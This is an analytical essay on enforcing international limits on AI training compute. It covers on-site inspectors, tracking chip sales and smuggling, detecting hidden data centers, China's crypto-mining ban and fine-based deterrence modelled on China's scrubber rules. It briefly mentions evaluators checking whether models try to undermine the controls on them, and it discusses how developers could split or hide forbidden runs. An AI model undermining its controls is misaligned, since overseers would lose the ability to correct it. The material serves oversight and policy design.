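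### Inspectors on site

Surprise inspections matter even more at data centers than at Chinese power plants, because an operator can stop a training job in seconds. Inspectors who work at the site permanently would be harder to prepare for, and American bank regulators already station examiners at the largest banks.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data center, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do at missile factories under the START treaty. Existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if both sides had access to them, and the paper describes the arrangement as feasible within two years. Cameras inside would focus on the chips, to show whether anyone added, removed or modified them. This monitoring would protect the instruments that measure computation, though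 it would not measure computation itself.

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders work inside them to assess safety, though not to enforce a limit. In October 2026 Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, but that Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive findings from its reports.

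This access has included some data on compute use. The parliamentary committee wanted to read METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in full. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators reviewed internal data on training compute and were confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the recent acceleration in AI R&D. They relied on the company's own figures, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

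According to the summary, METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety research and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this check midway. California's SB 27 and Dean and Larsen's plan would both require such figures. Anthropic could drop the check because the exercise was voluntary, but an authority enforcing a limit could not allow a company that choice.

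OpenAI's program does not appear to cover compute use at all. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside organizations that will study its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them.
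- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

The assessors can see much of what a compute inspector would need. The list quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes source code, training data and saved copies of models. METR will receive such copies from the reinforcement learning run, and Shavit's method would start from the same material. But the list does not include records of chip use, and an assessor who examines one run in detail may learn nothing about the others.

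Critics say the access is too narrow even for its intended purpose. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

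Conversations with staff would matter for a compute limit too, since an engineer may know about a run that is missing from the records. Outside evaluators have some reason to soften their criticism. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about losing access, but China's central inspectors had such powers and still had their own reasons to accept favorable reports.

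## Finding undeclared computing

Inspectors at declared data centers cannot detect a training run elsewhere. China's inspectors had a similar problem with sulfur and partly solved it with coal sales records, which showed how much fuel a province had burned regardless of what its power plants reported. Chip sales records are the nearest equivalent for computing. They could reveal that hundreds of thousands of chips were missing, but they might not reveal the loss of the roughly 16,000 needed for a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP.

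### Chip sales as a check

An authority would have far fewer chip sellers to audit than China, which had thousands of coal mines. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, covers five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) that together account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of that capacity at the end of 2025.

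Chips also leave records before anyone sells them. An AI chip needs a processor from an advanced factory, stacks of fast memory and a packaging plant to join the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much of each the leading designers use. If packaging plants had assembled 1.2 million chips and the designer had reported selling 1 million, an inspector could ask about the other 200,000.

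The public figures are too rough for this. Epoch pieces them together from earnings reports, analysts' estimates and the news, and most could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. A government could demand exact figures from the companies, but those would show only who first bought each chip. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its chips without something like the "know your customer" rules that banks follow.

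Chips also differ from coal in how long they last. A power plant can burn a ton of coal only once, so each year's coal sales limit that year's pollution. A chip lasts for several years, so the count has to include every chip that still works, even those sold before anyone kept track. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the computing capacity of the world's stock in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. If an authority failed to locate 1% of that stock, the missing chips could carry out nine runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time.

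Old chips soon become a small part of total computing power. The computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If total computing power grew that fast, today's chips would make up 40% of it after a year and 16% after two. But they could still train models until they wore out, and better algorithms would make them more useful. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 3 a year, 150,000 missing chips could do in two years' time what would take 1.35 million today.

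China's own chips are harder for foreigners to count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Even so, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March, equivalent in computing capacity to about 690,000 H100s. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would need about one in 43 of those Ascend chips.

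### Smuggled chips

American controls on exporting advanced chips to China, in force since October 2022, show what happens when evading a tracking system is profitable. The newest full estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

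| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The 2024 figure comes from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of its method.

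Epoch AI made two estimates of the computing power smuggled into China and combined them. For the first, it added up the cases alleged by prosecutors and journalists, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a central estimate of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by what each might sell in a year, which gave a central estimate of 700,000.

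The biggest unknown is what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch assumed between 10% and 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption, because the same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling at 10% as at 80%.

Comparing two sets of records worked better. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch, the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000, mostly newer and faster than the H100, would be enough for about seven hidden runs. PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that American prosecutors unsealed an indictment on December 8, 2026, alleging that a Chinese executive had diverted servers to China on the company's behalf. No court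 has tested the allegations yet. Megaspeed began importing chips in 2023, so a six-month training run could have finished long before the indictment.

Customs records can expose a gap in the same way. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per unit of computing in the largest smuggling case, the difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, though some of the servers may have been ordinary ones. In October 2026, Malaysia stopped a $12.2 million shipment of servers declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026).

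This check resembles the coal check, in which buyer and seller each kept a record of the sale. But this one worked only because Chinese importers had no reason to lie. Selling restricted American chips is legal in China, so the Chinese buyers could declare their servers truthfully. If China joined a compute limit and wanted to cheat, buyer and seller would both have a reason to hide the sale.

Searching public documents for named chips finds much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million and 56 restricted chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutions. It says these figures almost certainly understate the problem. The criminal case against employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, involves $2.5 billion of hardware on its own.

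The owner of a smuggled chip might declare it to a Chinese authority that wanted to know about it. Still, a determined and wealthy government lost track of far more of these chips than one illegal training run would need.

### The size of a hidden run

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in 180 days, on chips that can each do 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilization:

chips needed = 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 180 × 86,400) ≈ 16,000

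The last two numbers convert 180 days into seconds. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network, the machines draw about 22 megawatts. Cooling brings the site's total to about 27 megawatts.

| Run, over 180 days | H100 chips | Power before cooling | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI's draft treaty bans training | 160 | 0.2 megawatts | Twenty servers of eight chips |
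| 10^26 FLOP | 16,000 | 22 megawatts | Half the power of the first AI building at Horinger |
| 10^27 FLOP, Aguirre's proposed maximum | 160,000 | About 220 megawatts | More than all the AI buildings at Horinger in August 2026 |

A developer could halve the chips and power it needs by taking a year instead of 180 days. Newer hardware would also reduce both. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 6,400 of them could do the 10^26 run with perhaps 13 megawatts. Huawei's chips use more electricity for the same work. The run would take about 35 megawatts at the efficiency of the first AI building at Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which is one of China's largest AI data centers.

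### Satellites, electricity and informants

AI data centers are easy to spot from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: rows of cooling units with large fans, backup diesel generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts count the fans and measure their size to estimate how much heat a building can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can use. Epoch finds that these estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

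In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images to describe three zones of nearly identical buildings at Horinger. They excluded one zone because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. In the other two, colored "ghosts" around the fans showed that the blades were moving when the satellite passed, and water vapor above a tower suggested that the building below was in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that the first AI building opened in June 2025, with 42 megawatts and the equivalent of 19,000 H100s.

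Nobody was hiding Horinger, though. Construction began after an official ceremony, and the local government announced its progress. The satellites also could not identify the chips. Cottier and Bye inferred them from Huawei's sales, a method that would not work for a site full of smuggled hardware. They estimate that the whole campus has 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, a gap more than six times what a hidden run needs.

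Finding a site nobody has announced is harder. Epoch learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports and other databases, then examines them in overhead images. In December 2026 its database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, and Epoch warns that many sites below 100 megawatts may be missing. A hidden training run needs about 25 megawatts. Some buildings also show few outward signs of the computing inside. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. An intelligence agency has better satellites and more analysts, but it would still need a reason to look at one industrial building rather than thousands of others.

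Electricity use could provide the reason. Over 180 days the site would use about 117 million kilowatt-hours, at a nearly constant rate day and night. A grid company would notice a customer that large because it has to provide the connection, but many factories also run around the clock. An operator could buy a closed factory and use its existing connection, or generate power on site with gas turbines, which would keep the load off the grid's records but still require a gas supplier.

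The project would leave a financial trail as well. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computer power, or about $850 million for this one. Suppliers, banks and builders would all know something about it.

Staff could also reveal an undeclared site. If 200 people understood what the site was for and each had a 1% chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one would tell is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. With 50 people it falls to 39%. Real employees don't decide independently, and a government that ran the site could threaten them all, so the true chance might be much lower. But much of what outsiders know about chip smuggling came from people in the trade. Reporters for the *Wall Street Journal* spoke to 25 distributors in 2024, and reporters for the *New York Times* spoke to 11.

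### Training across many sites

A developer could divide the chips among several sites to make each one harder to find. If the run were split across 20 sites, each would need 800 chips and little more than a megawatt. Sites that small would be almost impossible to pick out in satellite images.

The difficulty is communication. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a copy of a trillion-parameter model would need 27 minutes to send its 2 terabytes of adjustments to the other copies. If the copies had to synchronize after every ten-second step, the chips would be idle over 99% of the time.

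Newer methods let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its results. If the sites synchronized every 500 steps and compressed the data to a quarter of its size, they would compute for 5,000 seconds and then communicate for 400. The run would take only 8% longer, if the model learned as well as it would at a single site.

How far that holds for the largest models is uncertain. Startups have trained 10-billion-parameter models on computers spread across continents. Training one on a trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is 1,700 times less than 10^26 but only 17 times less than the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training. Scattered computing is therefore already a serious problem for a limit as strict as MIRI's, but a more distant one for a limit of 10^26.

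A government could give a hidden project much faster connections. In December 2025, China activated a research network that links 40 cities, and Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* reports a claim that computing spread across it is 98% as efficient as computing in a single data center. The claim comes from the network project itself, and Introl sells data center services, so it is weak evidence that anyone could train a leading model this way.

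Dividing a training run among more sites also makes it more likely that inspectors will discover one. If they had a 5% chance of discovering each of 20 sites, they would have a 64% chance of discovering at least one, and its network traffic could lead them to the rest.

### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

China has already tried to find and shut down undeclared computing nationwide, in its campaign against Bitcoin mining. Bitcoin miners run specialized machines that make vast numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and the network pays new coins to whoever solves it first. In early 2021 China had more Bitcoin mining than any other country, much of it near cheap coal power in the north and hydropower in the southwest.

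In May 2021 the State Council's financial stability committee called for a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining, and the provinces carried it out. Inner Mongolia, which had missed its national energy targets, was already closing mines and set up a hotline for people to report them. Sichuan ordered power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines within days. In September the National Development and Reform Commission and ten other agencies told every province to list its mines, allow no new ones and phase out the rest.

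Their notice relied heavily on electricity use to find cryptocurrency mines. Provinces had to look for abnormal consumption and for power plants that supplied mines through private lines, which kept the mines out of the grid's figures. The notice also forbade mining under the name of a data center. Some provinces traced internet addresses that were exchanging data with mining services and found machines inside public institutions. That November, officials planned punitive electricity prices for miners, according to Singapore Management University's *China rectifies mining of cryptocurrency, plans to impose punitive electricity charges*.

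The best-known official to be punished was Xiao Yi, who led the Communist Party in Fuzhou, Jiangxi province, from 2015 to May 2021. Xiao went to Germany to arrange a $1.69 billion deal with a mining company for a project they called a "supercomputer computing service center", according to TechNode (2021). The Block (2021) traces the project to Xiao's campaign for a "digital economy" in the city. According to VOI's *Chinese Government Official Sentenced To Life In Prison*, the mine at one point ran more than 160,000 machines, and prosecutors said Xiao had told city departments to falsify statistical reports and reclassify the mine's electricity use.

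Xinmei Shen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that the mine used a tenth of Fuzhou's electricity. If each machine drew 1.3 kilowatts, which was typical at the time, the 160,000 machines needed about 200 megawatts, nine times as much as the hidden AI run. A load that size should have been impossible to miss, but it stayed out of the statistics because the city's leader wanted it left out.

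The party expelled Xiao in November 2021, and in August 2023 a court in Hangzhou sentenced him to life in prison. Mining was the lesser part of the case. Caixin's *Ex-Provincial Official Gets Life for Bribery and Aiding Crypto Mining* (2023) reports that Xiao had also taken more than 125 million yuan ($17.4 million) in bribes, and Bitcoinist gives the sentence for abuse of power as six years. Most of the conduct also predated the 2021 ban. The case was still a warning to other local leaders that helping a mine could end their careers, a risk they had long faced for missing targets under the cadre evaluation system.

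### How much mining stopped

The usual evidence for the ban's success comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimated China's share of the world's bitcoin mining at about 44% in May 2021 and zero in July and August. The share jumped to 22% in September and was still 21% in January 2022, second only to the United States.

Both the zero and the jump are suspect. Cambridge got its data from a few mining pools, which combine the work of many miners and split the rewards, and it located each miner by internet address. A miner in Sichuan who connected through a foreign server would appear to be abroad. The pools also covered only a little over a third of the world's mining. Cambridge thought that many Chinese miners had probably kept working behind foreign addresses, and then became less careful about hiding their location as the danger seemed to pass.

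A different measurement suggests that the initial collapse was mostly real. The computing power of the whole bitcoin network can be estimated from how quickly miners solve its puzzles, and false addresses don't affect the estimate. The network's computing power fell by about half between mid-May and early July 2021, at least as much as China's entire recorded share, so most Chinese machines must have stopped mining for a time. The world total recovered by the end of the year, as miners moved to countries such as the United States and Kazakhstan and some in China apparently switched their machines back on.

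Cambridge's monthly figures end in January 2022, and later estimates are rougher. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Bitcoin mining in China was recovering, and quoted an industry estimate that China had 14% of the world total, the third-largest share of any country. The network's total computing power had grown about sixfold since May 2021, so by that estimate China had more mining computing power under the ban than before it.

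The ban therefore worked very well for a few months and only partly after that. China could accept this because scattered illegal mines posed little threat to its main concerns, which were financial risk and energy use. A compute limit, however, could fail because of a single site.

Cryptocurrency mining is in some ways harder to suppress than AI training. Mining machines hardly need to communicate, so a miner can put ten in a farm building and ten in an apartment without reducing their output. A large training run needs thousands of chips with fast connections, which still favors a few big sites. But miners are easier to recognize once found, because their machines can only mine, while AI chips have other uses. Miners also have to send their results to a public network, which let outsiders see the collapse in 2021, whereas a secret model leaves no public trace until someone uses it.

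Beijing also wanted the mines gone. Its grid companies, telecom regulators and party investigators all worked against them, and a local leader who protected one was defying the central government. Those same bodies might protect an undeclared AI site. Xiao Yi disguised a mine as a supercomputing center because Chinese officials welcomed supercomputing centers, and they welcome them even more now.

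## Making evasion cost more than compliance

A power plant saved money every hour it left its scrubber off, and for years China's penalties were too small to outweigh the savings. A steep fine introduced in 2007 made running the scrubber the better choice, even for a plant that would probably escape detection. An AI developer deciding whether to break a compute limit would face a similar calculation but have far more to gain, and the fines in current AI laws are much too small to deter it.

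### What it cost to run a scrubber

Xu collected the costs of running sulfur scrubbers at six Chinese power plants. They ranged from $1.8 to $4.1 per megawatt-hour of electricity, compared with an American average of $1.55 in 2008. The sulfur in the coal made the biggest difference. Plants that burned coal with 3–4% sulfur paid roughly twice as much as those that burned coal with 1% or less, because they needed more limestone and more electricity for the pumps. Labor made up less than 5% of the cost.

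Running a scrubber cost Chinese plants an average of about 15 yuan ($2.2) per megawatt-hour, so a 300-megawatt plant that generated for 5,000 hours a year would spend about 23 million yuan a year on it. Selling the gypsum brought in little. Some of the plants Xu visited made hardly any profit, so the saving from switching the scrubber off was tempting.

### The fee, the premium and the penalty

China first charged coal-fired power plants for their SO2 emissions in 1992, as Xu, Williams and Socolow recount in *China's rapid deployment of SO2 scrubbers* (2009). The fee tripled between 2003 and 2005, and the government planned to double it again by 2010. Jiangsu province charged the higher rate from July 2007, while Henan province still charged the lower one in early 2010. At the lower rate, a plant that burned coal with 1% sulfur and had no working scrubber paid about $0.7 per megawatt-hour,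 much less than it cost to run a scrubber.

From 2004, new plants built with scrubbers could sell their electricity for an extra 15 yuan per megawatt-hour. In June 2006 the government extended this premium to older plants that added a scrubber. The premium matched the average cost of running a scrubber, but a plant could collect the premium and leave it off. In April 2007 the environmental agency announced that fewer than 40% of scrubbers were running reliably and continuously.

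The next month, the agency and the National Development and Reform Commission issued a rule on scrubber operation that took effect on July 1. It made plants return the premium for any electricity they generated with the scrubber off, and added a fine that depended on the operation rate for the year:

| Operation rate | Fine per megawatt-hour generated with the scrubber off | Example | Average premium left after fines, per megawatt-hour |
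|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 95% | $2.1 |
| 80–90% | $2.2 | 85% | $1.5 |
| Below 80% | $11 | 60% | −$3.1 |

The first band allowed for breakdowns. If the scrubber ran less than 80% of the time, the higher fine applied to all the electricity generated with it off. Slipping from just above 80% to just below therefore cost a 300-megawatt plant about 18 million yuan, most of what the scrubber cost to run for a year.

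The rule also listed the fines for lying about a scrubber. Under the air pollution law, a plant that submitted false reports paid at most 50,000 yuan, whereas the $11 fine would come to more than 110 million yuan if the same 300-megawatt plant left its scrubber off all year.

### When running the scrubber pays

Suppose a plant that runs its scrubber earns a certain profit on each megawatt-hour. If it secretly switches the scrubber off, it saves the operating cost. If inspectors catch it, it has to pay the full discharge fee, return the premium and pay the penalty. On average it then earns:

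profit + operating cost − chance of being caught × (fee + premium + penalty)

Running the scrubber pays better when this comes to less than the original profit. That gives Xu's condition:

chance of being caught > operating cost ÷ (fee + premium + penalty)

Xu applies it to Plant 3, a plant in the southwest that burned coal with about 3.5% sulfur. Its scrubber cost $4.1 per megawatt-hour to run, and its discharge fee at the lower rate was $2.5.

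| What Plant 3 could lose | Total per megawatt-hour | Chance of being caught needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fee only | $2.5 | 164%, which is impossible |
| Fee and premium | $4.7 | 87% |
| Fee, premium and $2.2 penalty | $6.9 | 59% |
| Fee, premium and $11 penalty | $15.7 | 26% |

With only the fee, inspections could not have helped, because Plant 3 could openly pay $2.5 and save $4.1. Once the plant could also lose the premium, inspections could deter it, but only if inspectors caught nearly every violation. The 2007 penalty lowered the required detection rate to about one in four. Xu estimates a rate of about one in seven for two plants that burned cleaner coal.

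The condition assumes a risk-neutral manager, who treats a 26% chance of losing $15.7 the same as a certain loss of $4.1. A manager afraid of being fired would comply even if the chance were lower. The condition also assumes that the manager knows the chance and that the plant pays the full penalty. According to a survey Xu cites, polluters facing a penalty first tried to negotiate with the environmental bureau or asked the local government to step in. If Plant 3 expected to negotiate the $11 down by half, the chance needed to make it comply would rise to 40%.

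Nobody knows what share of idle scrubbers inspectors caught. The five plants that paid the $11 penalty in 2009 were 1% of the 503 plants with scrubbers at the end of that year, but the number of other plants that were cheating is unknown. The chance of being caught was plausibly fairly high, since inspectors visited many plants once or twice a month and the 300 largest plants had 82% of the scrubber capacity.

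The timing suggests that the penalty mattered. Plants in Jiangsu reported their sudden improvement in July 2007, the month the rule took effect. The province also doubled its discharge fee that month, but for coal with 1% sulfur, this added only about $0.7 per megawatt-hour to what a cheating plant could lose, compared with up to $11 from the penalty.

Some plants kept cheating anyway. Beijing Review (2014) reported that in July 2014 the government announced penalties totaling 519 million yuan ($84 million) against ten power plants over their scrubbers, some of which the plants had deliberately shut down to save money or avoid monitoring. The penalties averaged about 52 million yuan per plant, more than twice the yearly running cost in the 300-megawatt example, so the managers who cheated presumably thought they were unlikely to be caught.

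### A fine large enough to deter a forbidden run

For a compute limit, the gain from the forbidden training run takes the place of the operating cost:

chance of being caught > gain from the run ÷ total loss if caught

Suppose the gain is $5 billion after computing costs. Nobody knows the true figure, but this one is modest for a leading developer. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the three months to September 2026, or $5 billion every 27 days (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

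No current law fines a developer for training too large a model, so any comparison has to use fines for other offenses. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation of its publishing and reporting duties. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The offenses include supplying misleading information and refusing to give the Commission access to a model (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

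Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025, according to a draft prospectus described in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026). It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about $50 billion.

| Size of fine | Amount | Chance of being caught needed |
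|---|---|---|
| SB 53 maximum for one violation | $1 million | 500,000%, impossible |
| EU maximum, based on 2025 revenue | $138 million | 3,600%, impossible |
| EU maximum, based on 2026 revenue | $1.5 billion | 330%, impossible |
| 10% of 2026 revenue | $5 billion | 99% |
| 40% of 2026 revenue | $20 billion | 25% |

If the fine for breaking a limit is smaller than the gain, it won't deter a developer even when detection is certain, because the developer still comes out ahead after paying. Xu visited a very profitable power plant in the same position. It earned well over $14 per megawatt-hour and stood to lose less than $14 if caught generating without its scrubber. The plant shut down a generating system while the scrubber was broken, but the fines alone gave it no reason to do so.

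The EU bases its maximum fines on the previous year's revenue, which also favors companies that grow quickly. Anthropic's maximum fine would be about 11 times as high in 2027 as in 2026, but if it broke a limit and paid the fine in 2026, the maximum would be based on its 2025 revenue.

Plant 3 could lose 3.8 times what it saved by cheating. For a gain of $5 billion, the same ratio would require a fine of about $19 billion. Anthropic could pay that, since Nolan reports that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. A smaller developer might go bankrupt before paying that much, so raising the fine further would not deter it. An authority could therefore require a deposit before any large training run, as American mining companies post bonds to pay for restoring the land.

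The chance in the formula is the chance that a violator actually pays the penalty, which is lower than the chance that inspectors notice the violation. If inspectors notice 60% of forbidden runs, can prove half of those, and win 80% of the cases in court, the chance of paying is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 24%.

A flat fine would also give a developer that had decided to break the limit no reason to stop just above it. China avoided this problem by charging for each megawatt-hour, and a compute fine could likewise rise with each FLOP. A fine of $20 billion for exceeding the limit by 10^27 FLOP is $20 per 10^18 FLOP, more than 11 times what the computing would cost at $2.50 per chip-hour. The authority could also allow a small margin for counting errors, as China allowed for breakdowns.

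This calculation assumes a gain of $5 billion, but the real gain could be much larger. Anthropic's prospectus says the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A developer that believed this could see a forbidden training run as necessary for its survival. Media reports in October 2026 put the valuation Anthropic was seeking at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. If a run protected even 5% of the lower figure, the gain would be $75 billion. With a one-in-four chance of paying, the fine would have to exceed $300 billion, about twice the money Anthropic had available.

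### Taking away chips, customers or the model

An authority could instead shut down a developer's computing. Anthropic has recently earned about $185 million in revenue a day, so a shutdown would cost it $20 billion in revenue in about three and a half months. It could not save much during the shutdown, because it has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

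A full shutdown would also punish customers who had done nothing wrong, and a government that used the models itself might not go through with it. A one-year ban on new training would let the developer keep serving customers while its competitors moved ahead. China did something similar when it stopped approving new projects by offending power companies but left their existing plants running. Enforcing such a ban would require meters that can distinguish training from other work.

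Cutting off electricity is simpler, because a grid company can do it without the developer's help. But a developer that rents space in several data centers could move its work elsewhere, and the cut would also stop every other company's work at the same site.

Losing access to a market can be just as expensive. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so an order to those three companies could stop about $8 billion in sales a quarter. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic said the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, in an unrelated dispute, could jeopardize billions of dollars in revenue. The threat of losing market access would be much weaker against a developer that sold mainly in another country or gave its models away.

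A regulator could also revoke a developer's license to train large models. It would not have to estimate the gain from the violation, since the developer would lose its future models along with the forbidden one. But if a country had only two or three leading developers, its government might be reluctant to revoke the license of one of them, and the threat would not deter developers who didn't believe it.

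Personal penalties work differently because the company's profit does not compensate an executive for a prison sentence. They may be especially useful where owners cannot dismiss the people in charge. Anthropic's seven cofounders hold power through a special class of shares, so outside investors angry about a fine could do little to them. Personal penalties are difficult to impose because prosecutors would have to prove that an executive knew how much compute a training run had used. This would be easier if that executive had to certify the figure.

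Deleting the model reduces the gain itself. The condition becomes:

chance of being caught > gain ÷ (fine + the part of the gain taken away)

If deletion took away 80% of the $5 billion, even the EU-sized fine of $1.5 billion would be enough at a 91% chance of being caught. Without deletion, that fine would not be enough even if detection were certain. Requiring deletion has some precedent. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Everalbum to delete facial recognition models built from users' photos without proper consent.

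### Rewards for staying within the limit

China's price premium covered the cost of complying and gave plants something to lose if they cheated. Electricity customers paid for much of the premium through higher prices. Under the 2007 rule, grid companies also had to buy first from plants with scrubbers, other things being equal, and the environmental agency gave priority to new plants designed without a duct for bypassing the scrubber. The rule also allowed rewards for people who correctly reported an idle scrubber.

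A government could offer public contracts, faster permits for data centers or protection from some lawsuits to AI developers that stay within the limit. If a developer caught exceeding the limit would also lose $3 billion in contracts, the fine needed to deter it at a 25% chance of being caught would fall from $20 billion to $17 billion. Rewarding developers with extra chips would be a mistake, because the chips would make a forbidden training run easier.

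Covering a developer's full cost of compliance, as the premium did for an average power plant, would be much harder. A plant's limestone and electricity bills show what its scrubber costs, but nobody can measure what a developer gives up by not training a model. Companies that could never have afforded to train the model would also have reason to claim the money.

Rewards for informants look more promising. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases. A tenth of a $20 billion fine would be $2 billion, enough to tempt an engineer to risk a career by speaking up. If such rewards doubled the chance of catching a violation from 25% to 50%, a $10 billion fine would deter as well as a $20 billion fine without them.

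### Catching a run before it ends

Provincial officials calculated and published each plant's operation rate every month but took back the money only once a year, in January. A late penalty still reduced pollution, because the plant had years of operation ahead and could cut its emissions at any time by switching the scrubber on. It could not recover the SO2 it had already released, but that gas soon left the air.

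A finished model lasts, and its owner can copy it. Even a model with a trillion parameters fits on a portable drive. Inspectors enforcing a deletion order could watch the developer erase every known copy and still miss a hidden one. The order would remove much of the commercial gain, because the developer could not openly sell a banned model. But the developer could still use a hidden copy for its own research, or train a smaller model on that copy's outputs.

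Stopping a run while it is under way is therefore much better than catching it afterward. Suppose a forbidden run would gain its developer $5 billion, and inspectors catch 60% of such runs. If they catch them only after the models are finished, and the developers keep the benefit, the fine has to exceed $8.3 billion to cancel out the gain. If they stop the same 60% before the models are useful, the average gain per attempt falls to $2 billion, and a fine of about $3.3 billion is enough.

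Inspectors have less time to catch an illegal training run than a polluting power plant. If they have a 5% chance of finding a violation each month, they have a 95% chance of catching a plant that leaves its scrubber off for five years, but only a 26% chance of catching a six-month training run. A developer with twice as many chips could finish in three months and cut that chance to 14%.
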